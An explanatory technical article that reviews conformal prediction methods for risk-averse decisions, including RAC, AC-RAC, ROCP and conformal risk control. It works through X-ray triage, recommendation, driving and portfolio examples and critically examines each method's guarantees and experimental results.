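*Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC)* describes a shortcut that finds one β from the calibration patients alone and uses it for everyone. This is quicker but loses the exact guarantee. The post also suggests finding β by bisection, which repeatedly halves a range of values. Bisection can miss the lowest suitable β because coverage sometimes falls as β rises. For example, if the patient in the last row of the table is healthy, the set is right at a low β, wrong at a medium β and right again at a high β.

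### How RAC performed

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a collection of chest X-rays with the four labels used here. They fine-tuned an Inception-v3 image classifier on 70% of the images and kept 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They used the utilities in the table.

They compared RAC with maximin on split conformal sets, using three scores: one minus the label's probability, the total probability of all more likely labels, and a version of the greedy score of Cortes-Gomez and colleagues adapted to maximin. They also compared it with best response, which recalibrates the model's probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

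RAC had higher average certificates than the other set-based methods at every α, and also higher average utility. Best response had the highest average utility, but it made many critical mistakes, choosing No Action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α = 0.02, RAC did so for under 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% below that of best response.

The 60% figure depends on the model as well as the decision rule. No Action has a higher expected utility than Additional Testing only if the probability of Normal is above 7/13, or about 0.54. So for most patients with COVID-19, the recalibrated model must have assigned Normal a higher probability than all three illnesses combined. With a better classifier, there would have been fewer mistakes for RAC to prevent.

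Best response also did better by the hospital's own measure of value. If the hospital finds best response's mistakes unacceptable, it may have set the utilities wrongly. If it lowered the utility of No Action for COVID-19 from 0 to, say, −50, best response would order many more tests. The case for RAC is stronger if the hospital wants a limit on how often certificates fail, or doesn't trust the model's probabilities even after recalibration.

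The other experiment used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 1 to 5. The system's utility is the rating minus 3 if it recommends a film and 0 if it doesn't. A critical mistake is recommending a film that the user rates 1 or 2. With α = 0.05, RAC made 75% fewer of these mistakes than best response, but its average utility was 15% lower.

When RAC does not recommend a film, its formula puts all five ratings in the set, because not recommending is worth 0 whatever the rating. When it recommends one, the set is {5} or {4, 5}. A user who saw the sets would learn nothing about a rejected film's rating, not even whether the model predicted a 1 or a 3.

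### A guarantee for each action

An average guarantee can hide an action that often goes wrong, as happens with RAC in practice. When Zhu and colleagues ran RAC on the X-ray data with α = 0.05, its sets were right for 95.3% of patients overall, but for only 87.1% of those who received one action the researchers singled out.

Requiring 95% coverage among the patients who get each action is circular, because the sets determine who gets which action. Suppose only 90% of the patients on antibiotics have pneumonia. Maximin picks Antibiotics only when the set is {Pneumonia}, so adding a label to a patient's set moves that patient to Additional Testing. The hospital can therefore raise coverage in the antibiotics group only by moving doubtful cases out of it, which also changes coverage in the testing group.

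Zhu and colleagues handle this with action-conditional RAC (AC-RAC), which replaces β with a separate threshold λ for each action. Each patient gets the coverage t that maximises

θ(x, t) + λ × (t − (1 − α)),

where λ is the threshold for the action a(x, t). Coverage above the target earns a bonus and coverage below it incurs a penalty, at a rate that depends on the action.

With α = 0.1, No Action scores 10 − 0.4λ for the unclear patient and Additional Testing scores 4 + 0.1λ, where λ is each action's own threshold. If both thresholds are 12, the scores are equal, as in RAC at β = 12. But the hospital can now raise the threshold for No Action alone. Above 15, the patient gets the test even if the threshold for Additional Testing is zero.

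To find the thresholds, the algorithm starts them all at zero and works out every calibration patient's action and set. It raises an action's threshold if the sets are right too rarely among the patients who get that action, and lowers it if they are right more often than necessary. It then repeats these steps, up to 300 times in the X-ray experiment. Like RAC, it runs the whole procedure once for each label the new patient might have.

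Zhu and colleagues state that the resulting sets have coverage of at least 1 − α for each action. They also state that coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most K/((n + 1)p), where K is the number of actions, n is the number of calibration patients, and p is the probability of choosing the action. With about 2,100 calibration patients, the excess is at most 0.2 percentage points for an action that 91% of patients receive. For an action that 2.7% receive, the maximum excess is about 7 points, which puts the upper limit on coverage above 100% and makes it uninformative.

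The thresholds minimise a loss function, and the proof uses a condition that holds at the minimum of a continuous function. But this loss can jump when a small change in a threshold switches a patient's action, and the condition may fail at a jump. The convergence argument has a similar problem because it uses an inequality for convex functions. In the X-ray test, AC-RAC's coverage for the singled-out action was 92.7%, above RAC's 87.1% but below the 95% target. The shortfall could be due to chance, or the guarantee could be only approximate.

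The guarantee is still an average over everyone who gets the same action. At the hospital with mostly healthy patients, everyone gets No Action, and the sets are right for 93.2% of patients. This meets a 90% target for each action, so AC-RAC would also allow the hospital to send the unclear patients home.

### Why the equivalence goes only one way

When the guarantee must hold for each action, a policy that meets the target may not produce suitable sets, because maximin can change some patients' treatment. Suppose half of the patients certainly have pneumonia. Each of the others has pneumonia with probability 0.5, a lung opacity with probability 0.3, and is healthy with probability 0.2. A doctor gives everyone antibiotics, with a certificate of 10 for the first half and 4 for the second. The certificate holds for all of the first half and 80% of the second, so it holds for 90% of the people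 on antibiotics, which is enough when α = 0.1.

The sets that match these certificates are {Pneumonia} for the patients who certainly have it and {Pneumonia, Lung Opacity} for the others. Maximin separates the uncertain patients from the certain ones by assigning them Additional Testing, which is worth at least 7 whichever label in their set is true. Their sets contain the true label only 80% of the time, so the sets miss the target for that action, although the original policy met the target for every action.

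Zhu and colleagues expect the restriction to matter most when one action is fairly good for everyone and another is excellent for a few easy cases. A policy can reserve the specialised action for those cases, but with sets, patients near the boundary may need larger sets or have to receive the default action.

### What AC-RAC did with the X-rays

Zhu and colleagues report the following shares of patients for each action at α = 0.05. The ordinary conformal sets use one minus the label's probability as the score.

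| | AC-RAC | RAC | Ordinary conformal sets | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4.9% | 30.9% | 4.7% | 44.5% |
| Antibiotics | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Quarantine | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Additional Testing | 91.3% | 68.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% |
| Mean set size | 3.37 | 3.25 | 2.47 | none |

AC-RAC made critical errors for 0.35% of patients, compared with 3.99% for RAC. Its average certificate was slightly lower than RAC's, but higher than those of the ordinary conformal methods. It was also the only method that ever chose Quarantine, the ideal action for COVID-19. When the researchers enlarged the table to as many as ten actions, AC-RAC's critical error rate stayed at 0.21%, while RAC's ranged from 3.35% to 4.70%.

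Much of the improvement comes from testing nearly everyone. Additional Testing is never the worst action for any condition, so a hospital could avoid all critical mistakes by testing every patient, without using a model. AC-RAC chooses a different action for about 9% of patients. Whether that makes it worth using depends on how much those patients gain and what the tests actually cost.

AC-RAC's sets are only 3.7% larger than RAC's, which Zhu and colleagues cite as evidence that AC-RAC is not overly conservative. But RAC's sets are already very large for a problem with four labels. If the patients AC-RAC doesn't test have one-label sets, those it does test have sets of about 3.6 labels on average. Such sets rule out almost nothing, so a doctor would learn more from the recommended action and its certificate.

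The method produces large sets because it adds labels whenever they don't lower the certificate. The ordinary conformal sets were much smaller, at 2.47 labels, but acting on them sent 95.1% of patients for testing, compared with 68.4% for RAC. Set size is therefore a poor measure of how useful the sets are for this decision.

The reported figures for RAC are slightly inconsistent. Maximin picks No Action or Antibiotics only for one-label sets, and RAC chose these actions for 31.6% of patients. Even if every other patient's set contained all four labels, the mean set size would be only 3.05, but the reported mean is 3.25. The set sizes and the action shares may come from different random splits of the data, or the program may not have applied maximin to exactly the reported sets.

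On MovieLens, AC-RAC also reduced critical mistakes and came closest to the target coverage for both actions. Its average utility stayed within 5% of RAC's.

### When the action changes the outcome

Some outcomes depend on the action, such as whether a customer visits a shop's website after getting an email. For these outcomes, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* builds one set for each action and requires coverage only for the outcome of the chosen action.

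This requirement is also circular, since the sets determine the action, but the method avoids the problem by splitting the data. It chooses the policy on one part, then keeps the policy fixed while calibrating β on another. The calibration uses only past cases in which the action taken was the one the policy would choose. It gives more weight to cases in which that action was unlikely, so that they represent similar cases that received a different action.

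In a simulation with three actions, RAC's coverage was slightly below the target because the past data came from a different mix of actions. On data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, its coverage was consistently too high. The new method stayed close to the target and had higher average certificates. At larger values of α, it also sent emails to more customers than RAC did.

The hospital could also get a guarantee for each action by splitting its data. It would use one part to fix the treatment policy, so that each patient's group no longer depended on the certificates. If every action had enough patients, it could then use the other part to calibrate the certificates separately for each action. The doctor would have to follow the fixed policy, because applying maximin to the resulting sets could lead to a different treatment, which the guarantee would not cover.

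## What about outcomes outside the set?

RAC's certificates may fail in a share α of cases, and its objective doesn't include the size of the losses when they do. An agent who minimises expected loss can't ignore those cases, since a 5% chance of losing 100 adds as much to the expected loss as a certain loss of 5. Wang and Dobriban work out how such an agent should act on a prediction set.

### The worst expected loss

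Suppose the agent knows only that the outcome is in S with probability at least 1 − α. For a given action, call its largest loss over S the inside loss and its largest loss over all other outcomes the outside loss. Wang and Dobriban prove that the action's highest possible expected loss is

inside loss + α × max(0, outside loss − inside loss).

To see why, let q be the probability that the outcome is in S. The expected loss is at most q × inside loss + (1 − q) × outside loss. This bound is linear in q, and q lies between 1 − α and 1, so the maximum is at one of those two values. If the outside loss is larger, the worst distribution has q = 1 − α and puts the remaining α on the worst outcome outside S. If the inside loss is at least as large, the worst distribution has q = 1, so the outcomes outside S make no difference.

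The agent then picks the action with the lowest value of this figure. This rule is Γ-maximin under the coverage reading of the set, written for losses instead of utilities. When α = 0, it is the same as maximin over S.

Wang and Dobriban prove that no policy based on the sets has a lower worst-case average loss than this rule. Like the parallel result for maximin, the theorem constrains only what the doctor does with the least favourable set. The better reason to use the rule for every patient is that it gives the lowest bound on expected loss available from each set.

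### Higher stakes

Wang and Dobriban turn the utilities in the X-ray example into losses by subtracting each from 10. They also make a second table, in which the losses for serious mismatches are ten times as large.

| True condition | No Action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
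| Lung Opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The losses for healthy patients and for Additional Testing are the same in both tables.

Suppose S = {Normal}. No Action has an inside loss of 0 and an outside loss of 100, so its worst expected loss is 100α. Additional Testing has an inside loss of 6 and an outside loss no higher than that, so its worst expected loss is 6. The doctor should therefore choose No Action if α is below 6% and Additional Testing if it is above. With the original losses, the worst expected loss of No Action is 10α, so the choice would switch at α = 60%. Maximin picks No Action at every α in both tables.

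The other sets with one label have similar thresholds. This table gives the value of α above which the rule switches to Additional Testing.

| Prediction set | Choice below the threshold | Original losses | Higher losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Normal} | No Action | 60% | 6% |
| {Pneumonia} | Antibiotics | 60% | 4.5% |
| {COVID-19} | Quarantine | 50% | 3.0% |

For {Lung Opacity} and for every set with two or more labels, the rule picks Additional Testing at any α. With the higher losses, it sends a patient home only if α is below 6%. Above 6%, it orders the test for every patient, so the prediction set has no effect on treatment. A hospital can calculate these thresholds from its loss table before it trains a model.

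### How ROCP builds its sets

Risk-optimal conformal prediction (ROCP), the method that Wang and Dobriban propose, designs the sets for this rule. Like RAC, it can give each patient a different coverage t. For each action, let θ be the lowest loss level that the action stays within with probability at least t, and let M be the action's largest loss for any outcome. ROCP gives the action the score

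t × θ + (1 − t) × M.

The rule picks the action with the lowest score. The set contains every outcome for which that action's loss is at most θ. RAC's objective uses only θ, so the second term, which covers outcomes outside the set, is new.

The extra term can change the treatment. The unclear patient from the RAC example has probabilities of 0.50 for Normal, 0.40 for Pneumonia, 0.06 for COVID-19 and 0.04 for Lung Opacity. With t = 0.5 and the original losses, No Action scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and Additional Testing scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. ROCP therefore picks Additional Testing, with the set {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}. At the same coverage, RAC picks No Action, with the set {Normal}.

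ROCP divides coverage among patients using a single parameter β, as RAC does. Raising the unclear patient's coverage from 0.5 to 1 raises the score from 4.5 to 6, so the patient gets all four labels once β is above 3. The treatment is Additional Testing at either coverage level. At the hospital where nine patients in ten are 98% likely to be healthy, RAC sent everyone home, while ROCP sends home only those nine in ten and tests the unclear patients, which also gives the unclear patients higher expected utility.

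But the unclear patient's set is a strange description of the patient, because it leaves out Normal, the most likely condition, and is wrong half the time. The set makes sense only together with the test, whose loss is at most 6 even if the patient is healthy. A doctor who read the set as a list of likely diagnoses would conclude that the patient was ill.

ROCP calibrates β with the same procedure as RAC, which guarantees marginal coverage. It then chooses the final action by applying the worst-expected-loss rule to the finished set, with the same α for every patient. This last step can replace the design's action with one that has a higher expected loss. Suppose the hospital uses the higher losses with α = 0.1, and the patients who are 98% likely to be healthy have a 2% chance of pneumonia. The design gives them {Normal} and No Action, with a score of 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is also the expected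 loss. But the last step allows for a 10% chance of a miss, so No Action has a worst expected loss of 10, and the patients get the test instead. The test's expected loss is 5.94, almost three times that of No Action.

### What marginal coverage guarantees

The formula assumes conditional coverage, but the ROCP algorithm guarantees only marginal coverage. Wang and Dobriban say it is hard to establish how close the algorithm comes to the theoretical optimum.

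With only marginal coverage, the bound can fail even on average. Suppose α = 0.05 and the hospital uses the higher losses. Half of the patients get {Normal} and No Action, with a worst expected loss of 5, and the other half get all four labels and Additional Testing, with a worst expected loss of 6. The average of these bounds is 5.5. Sets with all four labels are never wrong, so 95% coverage overall allows {Normal} to be wrong for 10% of the patients who get it. Their expected loss could then be 10, and the average over all patients could be 8. If everyone got Additional Testing, the average loss would be at most 6. Maximin's certificates avoid this problem because they require only marginal coverage.

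*Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) derives a bound on expected loss that does follow from marginal coverage. For sets with 99% coverage, the patients' individual probabilities of a miss average at most 1%, so by Markov's inequality at most one patient in ten has a probability above 10%. The doctor can therefore use 99% sets but put 10% into the formula in place of 1%, and the resulting bound holds for at least 90% of patients, averaged over possible calibration samples.

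This way of getting a valid bound makes decisions too cautious. With the higher losses, a patient with the set {Normal} would get the test even though the sets are right 99% of the time. The bound also covers 90% of patients on average, not each individual patient. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a guarantee for each patient would require repeated outcomes for the same X-ray or strong assumptions about how outcomes arise.

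### The X-ray experiment

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment of Kiyani and colleagues with both loss tables and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data. They compared ROCP with RAC, best response, and three kinds of conformal sets built without using these losses. They tried both maximin and the worst-expected-loss rule with each of these three kinds of sets.

With the original losses, ROCP and RAC had similar worst expected losses at every α. ROCP made fewer critical mistakes than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. Best response had the lowest average loss and far more critical mistakes. On the ordinary conformal sets, maximin and the worst-expected-loss rule performed almost identically because, given the thresholds for these losses, they pick the same action for every non-empty set when α is below 50%. ROCP's advantage over RAC in critical mistakes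 must therefore come from its sets, since maximin would have chosen the same treatments on ROCP's sets.

With the higher losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew. ROCP's average loss stayed stable and was almost as low as best response's, and ROCP made almost no critical mistakes. At α = 0.05 and above, the worst-expected-loss rule also did better than maximin on the ordinary conformal sets.

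RAC did badly because the higher losses don't affect its choices. Its certificates depend only on the losses of 0 for the ideal action and the losses for Additional Testing, which are the same in both tables. Given the same forecasts, RAC therefore sends the same patients home, even though the loss from each mistake is now ten times as large.

ROCP's success at α above 6% is less impressive than it looks, because its rule then tests everyone (leaving aside empty sets, for which the formula is undefined), and testing everyone prevents critical mistakes even without a model. A fairer evaluation would use α below 6%, where the sets still affect who gets treated and who goes home.

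### The driving experiment

The second experiment uses photographs from BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. The outcome is whether something is close ahead, whether a vehicle is close on the left and whether one is close on the right, so there are eight possible outcomes. An object detector supplies the probabilities, and the system can keep going, turn left, turn right or stop. Wang and Dobriban call this a "toy static hazard-decision benchmark" in their final abstract, since each photograph is a separate decision and nothing moves.

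A collision adds 60 to the loss. Continuing adds nothing if the road ahead is clear. Stopping adds 6 if the road is clear and 2 if it is blocked, while turning towards a free side adds 5 and 3 respectively.

Maximin can take a large risk for a small gain. Suppose both sides are free in every outcome in the set, but the road ahead may be clear or blocked. Within the set, turning has a worst loss of 5 and stopping has a worst loss of 6, so maximin chooses turning. If there is in fact a vehicle on the side the car turns toward, the loss can be 65. The worst expected loss of turning is therefore 5 + 60α, and Wang and Dobriban's rule chooses stopping once α is above 1/60, or about 1.7%.

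In the experiment, at an α of about 3%, RAC's average loss began to rise and the worst-expected-loss rule began to outperform maximin on the ordinary conformal sets. No other method had a lower average loss than ROCP at any α, and ROCP caused fewer collisions than RAC in the hazardous scenes. So its extra caution didn't raise average loss here, although it did in the X-ray experiment with the original losses. This result also depends on the chosen losses. The loss from stopping is never more than 6, so if α is above 10%, the rule stops whatever the set contains.

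### When one extreme loss decides

The formula needs an upper limit on the loss outside the set. Suppose a shop must decide how much to order and its loss from unmet demand has no limit. For any α above zero, every order has an infinite worst-case expected loss, because some of the probability could fall on arbitrarily high demand. The rule therefore can't rank the orders, while maximin still can, since it uses only demand inside the predicted interval.

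A finite but extreme loss can cause the same problem. Suppose the hospital adds a fifth condition to the higher-loss table, one that affects one patient in a million and makes further tests dangerous. For these patients, Additional Testing has a loss of 1,000 and the other actions have the same losses as for Lung Opacity. With S = {Normal} and α = 0.1, the worst expected loss of Additional Testing rises from 6 to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 105.4. The worst expected loss of No Action stays at 10, so the doctor now sends the patient home. The decision changes for every patient with this set, even though almost none of them have the new condition, because the rule's worst case assigns it the full 10% probability.

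The hospital could leave the condition off the list, but someone would then have to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to count, and the formula provides no criterion for that. Zhang and Zhu offer a partial remedy that uses several nested sets to limit how much probability can fall on remote outcomes. Suppose the doctor has a 95% set inside a 99% set, gives the two equal weight and wants a bound that holds for 80% of patients. The worst distribution can then put up to 50% probability on outcomes that only the larger set contains, but at most 8.3% on outcomes outside both. Since 8.3% of a loss of 1,000 is 83, the rare condition would still dominate.

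Another approach uses the model's probabilities for the outcomes outside the set. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, minimise conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Their policy fixes a loss level and picks the action with the smallest expected loss above it. At the best level, the outcomes with losses up to that level form a prediction set with marginal coverage of 1 − α. The policy thus minimises the average excess loss outside the set, whereas maximin minimises the largest loss inside it. A one-in-a-million condition then has little influence, as long as the model also gives it a tiny probability.

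One test of the policy used a simulated base station that aims a radio beam at a phone whose location is known only roughly. The goal was to keep the average loss in the worst 20% of cases below 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy met this target in all 500 trials, while a value-at-risk baseline missed it in 53.4% of them. The baseline was at a disadvantage because it wasn't calibrated for that target.

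Conditional value at risk is a worst case over distributions close to the model's estimate, as Löhr and colleagues explain, so it offers no protection if the true distribution is further away. Farzaneh and Simeone guard against a bad model by checking the policy's losses on calibration data. This check can stop the hospital from using an overly risky policy, but it requires an upper limit on the loss.

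## Can expected loss be controlled instead of coverage?

A coverage target treats every miss as equally bad, so the methods described so far account for losses separately, when they build the sets or choose the action. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) sets a target for the average loss instead. Its method takes a system with one adjustable setting and uses calibration data to find the least conservative value that meets the target.

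### The calibration rule

Call the setting λ, with higher values meaning more caution. In the X-ray example, a label could enter the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 1 − λ, so raising λ enlarges the sets. Each calibration case i has a loss L_i(λ), which never exceeds a known limit B. The method requires that a case's loss never rises as λ rises, and that the most cautious setting keeps every case's loss at or below the target α. It then uses the smallest λ for which

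(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The new case's loss is unknown, so the formula uses B, the largest possible loss. With 99 calibration patients, losses between 0 and 1, and a target of 0.1, the calibration losses plus B may total at most 10. Since B is 1, the calibration losses may total at most 9.

Controlling expected loss lets the hospital give more weight to missing an illness such as COVID-19 than to leaving out Normal. Suppose it assigns a loss of 1 to a set that misses an illness and 0.1 to a set that wrongly leaves out Normal. Eight sets of the first kind and ten of the second would then reach the allowed total loss of 9. Ordinary conformal prediction would count these as 18 misses, twice as many as it allows.

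Conformal prediction is the special case in which a miss has a loss of 1 and a hit has a loss of 0. The 99 calibration patients can then include at most nine misses, so the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, as in the four-step recipe.

The proof uses λ*, the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. The hospital can't compute λ*. But because λ* doesn't depend on the order of the cases, exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ* equals the expected value of their average loss, which is at most α. The setting that the method picks is at least as cautious as λ*, because the formula uses the largest possible loss for the new case. More caution never raises a loss, so the new case's expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most α.

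The method is also only slightly more cautious than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the cases are independent, the losses are non-negative, and losses don't tend to jump at any particular λ. With 99 patients and a target of 0.1, the expected loss is between 0.08 and 0.1.

Their 2022 experiments included images of polyps in the gut. A model gave each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels the system missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target loss of 0.1, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987.

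### What the hospital still has to decide

An average loss of 0.1 could mean that the system misses a tenth of every polyp, or that it misses one polyp in ten completely. The guarantee is the same in both cases, although a doctor would worry much more about the second.

The method also takes the family of outputs as given. Suppose the hospital wants to limit how often it sends ill patients home, and counts each such case as a loss of 1. One family of policies sends a patient home if the model's probability of Normal is above λ and otherwise orders Additional Testing. Another family uses the same threshold but gives Antibiotics to everyone else. Both families send the same patients home at each λ, so the method picks the same λ and gives the same guarantee. But for a patient with COVID-19, the test is worth 8 and antibiotics only 3, so someone has to choose the better family before calibration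 starts.

In this example λ tunes a policy directly, without a prediction set. If λ tunes sets instead, a doctor who receives {Normal, Pneumonia} still needs a rule such as maximin to pick a treatment.

*Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (He, Adam and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to radiotherapy. Physicists measure each treatment plan before use, and a plan is safe if the delivered dose matches the intended one at 95% or more of the measured points. The system predicts an interval for this percentage, and a plan can skip measurement if the whole interval is above 95%. The loss is 1 if an unsafe plan skips measurement. Widening the intervals can only send more plans to be measured, so it never raises this loss.

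However, the average includes both safe and unsafe plans. If 1% of plans are unsafe, letting every plan skip measurement gives an average loss of 0.01. A hospital that wants to catch 90% of unsafe plans should calibrate on unsafe plans alone. He and colleagues also average the interval widths from training instead of recalibrating afterwards, and they acknowledge that this may lose the theoretical guarantee.

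### When caution raises the loss

The loss in the radiotherapy example leaves out the physicists' time. If a loss includes the downsides of caution, more caution can increase the loss. In the X-ray example, the loss can be defined as (10 − utility)/10. When the set {Pneumonia} grows to {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, maximin switches from Antibiotics to Additional Testing. The loss falls from 0.7 to 0.2 if the patient has COVID-19, but rises from 0 to 0.3 if the patient has pneumonia.

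The proof requires the new case's loss to be no higher at the more cautious setting. Most practical decisions have losses that can violate this condition, so the proof fails for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

The cause is that a bad setting can pass calibration by luck. Suppose a system has 1,000 bad settings, each of which causes a loss of 1 on any given case with probability 0.2, independently of the other settings. A final, most cautious setting never causes a loss. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 0.1, a bad setting passes if it causes at most nine losses, which has a probability of about 0.27%. But the method takes the first setting that passes, and there is about a 93% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will. The expected loss on a new case is therefore 0.93 × 0.2 = 0.19, almost twice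 the target. With 100 bad settings, it falls to 0.05.

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest "monotonising" the loss, replacing a case's loss at each setting with its largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make it useless. In the X-ray example, the most cautious setting gives every patient all four labels, so everyone is tested, and testing a healthy patient has a loss of 0.6. After monotonising, a healthy patient has a loss of at least 0.6 at every setting, even those where the doctor correctly sends the patient home. The target must then be at least 0.6, which the hospital could meet by testing everyone.

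Conformal risk control works best when more caution reduces one harm but has a different downside. The loss measures the harm, and choosing the least cautious permitted setting limits the downside.

### Corrections for losses that can rise

Two papers from 2026 keep the original loss and aim for a stricter target. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, base the correction on the number of settings. With m settings and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

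√(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

For 100 settings, this is 0.018 with 10,000 calibration cases and 0.056 with 1,000. With 99 cases it is about 0.18, so a hospital with so little data can't use the correction for a target of 0.1. A proof also shows that the excess does shrink this slowly in the worst case.

They tested the correction on an object detector for photographs. The loss combined the share of objects missed with a penalty for long lists of detections, and the target was 0.33. The uncorrected method had an average loss close to the target and listed 5.1 detections per photograph. Monotonising increased the number of detections to 12.6, while the new correction increased it to 8.7.

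Aldirawi and colleagues stress that the uncorrected method exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits, compared with about 1% for theirs. But the guarantee is for the average loss over splits, and a method that exactly meets its target on average would be expected to exceed it in about half of them. Their own guarantee requires a fallback setting that meets the stricter target, about 0.29 here. The fallback's measured loss was about 0.32, so their guarantee probably doesn't apply to this experiment.

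*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases the correction on stability. Let β be a bound on how much higher a case's loss is, on average, when the algorithm picks λ from the other n cases instead of all n + 1. If the algorithm keeps the expected loss to α − β when it uses all n + 1 cases, it keeps it to α when it uses only the calibration data. When a more cautious λ never raises the loss, β is zero and the original guarantee follows.

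One of his tests used an image classifier that can decline to answer and should be right 90% of the time when it answers. Requiring more confidence before it answers can lower its accuracy, because this can exclude correct answers. With 1,000 calibration images, β was about 0.006, and accuracy without correction was just under 90%. In a test on polyp images, where the loss was the share of marked pixels that were not part of a polyp, β was about 0.00007.

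These corrections are far smaller than the worst case because neighbouring settings of a real system usually produce similar losses. Testing a thousand settings therefore gives fewer than a thousand independent chances for a loss to look low by luck. However, Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data and has no proof that the estimate is high enough.

### Controlling the worst cases

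A target for the average loss still allows a few disastrous cases. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend the method to conditional value at risk, which for losses is the average over the worst cases. If the worst cases make up a share s of the total, they choose a level t using separate data and replace each loss L with

t + max(0, L − t) / s.

For any t, the expected replaced loss is at least the conditional value at risk. If the original loss never rises as caution increases, neither does the replaced loss, so the hospital can apply the same calibration rule to it.

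Suppose the hospital wants the average loss in the worst 10% of cases to be at most 0.5, and sets t = 0.2. The largest possible loss, 1, becomes 0.2 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2. With 99 calibration cases, the replaced losses can total at most 50 − 8.2 = 41.8, so the original losses can exceed 0.2 by at most 2.2 in total.

Yeh and colleagues also address how calibrating a finished model can worsen its performance. When they required a polyp detector to miss at most 1% of polyp pixels, it wrongly marked up to 80% of healthy pixels. Conformal risk training reduces this problem by including calibration in training. It sets λ on half of each training batch, measures the model's performance at that λ on the other half, and adjusts the model accordingly. After training, it sets the final λ on fresh calibration data. This lowered the false positive rate by 23–42% on average across the targets they tried. In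 a simulation of battery trading with a limit on tail losses, it raised average profit by 7.2–22.6% compared with calibrating only after training.

Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, go further and allow any weighting that counts worse losses more heavily. They use this method to steer vehicles around obstacles. But the weights depend on the loss distribution, which they have to estimate, so in practice the guarantee depends on how good the estimate is.

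### Using the rest of the loss budget

Assuming the largest possible loss for the new case is often too pessimistic. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to remove some of this pessimism.

Bai and Ramdas prove that if a rule ignores the order of the calibration data, it meets the target for all exchangeable data exactly when its leave-one-out losses add up to at most (n + 1)α for every possible collection of n + 1 cases. These losses come from leaving out each case in turn, calibrating on the others and recording the loss of the case left out. If the total is lower, their method divides the difference equally among the n + 1 cases, then lowers λ as far as the new case's share allows, whatever that case turns out to be. The result still meets the target and is never more cautious than the original method. Repeating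 the process can reduce the caution a little further.

In their smallest example, the loss is 1 − λ for one kind of case and half that for the other, and the target expected loss is 0.5. After two calibration cases of the milder kind, the original method gives λ = 0.5. Using the fact that the next case's loss can't exceed 1 − λ lowers this to 0.25. One round of the new method lowers it to 0.2, and further rounds bring it towards 0.125.

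The method is based on a general principle called e-closure, which uses e-values to determine a set of permitted actions. The user can pick any of these actions after seeing the data without losing the guarantee. The user can therefore consider preferences that the loss doesn't include, but still needs a way to choose.

Bai and Ramdas tested the new method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with 50 calibration images and a target loss of 0.15. The original method had an average loss of 0.142. After 500 rounds of the new method, the loss was 0.1496 and the average set had shrunk from 10.8 labels to 8.9. The 500 rounds took about 140 milliseconds per image, but the first 50 achieved at least 95% of the gain. The improvement matters mainly when calibration data are scarce, because with 1,000 calibration cases and losses up to 1, the tightness bound already puts the original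 method's expected loss within 0.002 of the target. The new method still requires losses that never rise with caution.

### Robustness and regret in optimisation problems

Some decisions are plans with many parts, such as a portfolio of shares or a set of delivery routes, and the outcome is a list of returns or costs. Analysts often build a prediction set for the whole list and use maximin again, picking the plan with the best worst case over the set. That worst case is a certificate for the plan. But as with the X-rays, the certificate can hold even when the outcome is outside the set.

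In *Conformal Robustness Control*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore drop the coverage requirement and instead require the certificate to hold 90% of the time. (They call their method CRC, which is also the usual abbreviation for conformal risk control.) In an example with two assets, sets with 90% coverage gave a certificate that held 98% of the time and limited the loss to 1.93. With their constraint, the certificate held 90% of the time and limited the loss to 1.25, although the sets contained the true outcome only 56% of the time.

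This is consistent with the theorem of Kiyani and colleagues that an agent loses nothing by using sets with the right coverage. The theorem allows sets of any shape, while Hu and colleagues use boxes and ellipsoids to keep the optimisation manageable. An ellipsoid around the forecast leaves out unexpectedly high returns as well as low ones. High returns don't break a certificate, so requiring coverage makes the ellipsoid larger than it needs to be.

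On US share prices with α = 0.1, the new ellipsoids gave an average certificate of 1.03, compared with 6.35 for ordinary conformal ellipsoids. The ordinary ellipsoids' certificates held 99.9% of the time. The average daily return rose only from 0.069% to 0.077%. The main benefit was therefore a more realistic limit on losses, which matters to investors who must hold reserves against them.

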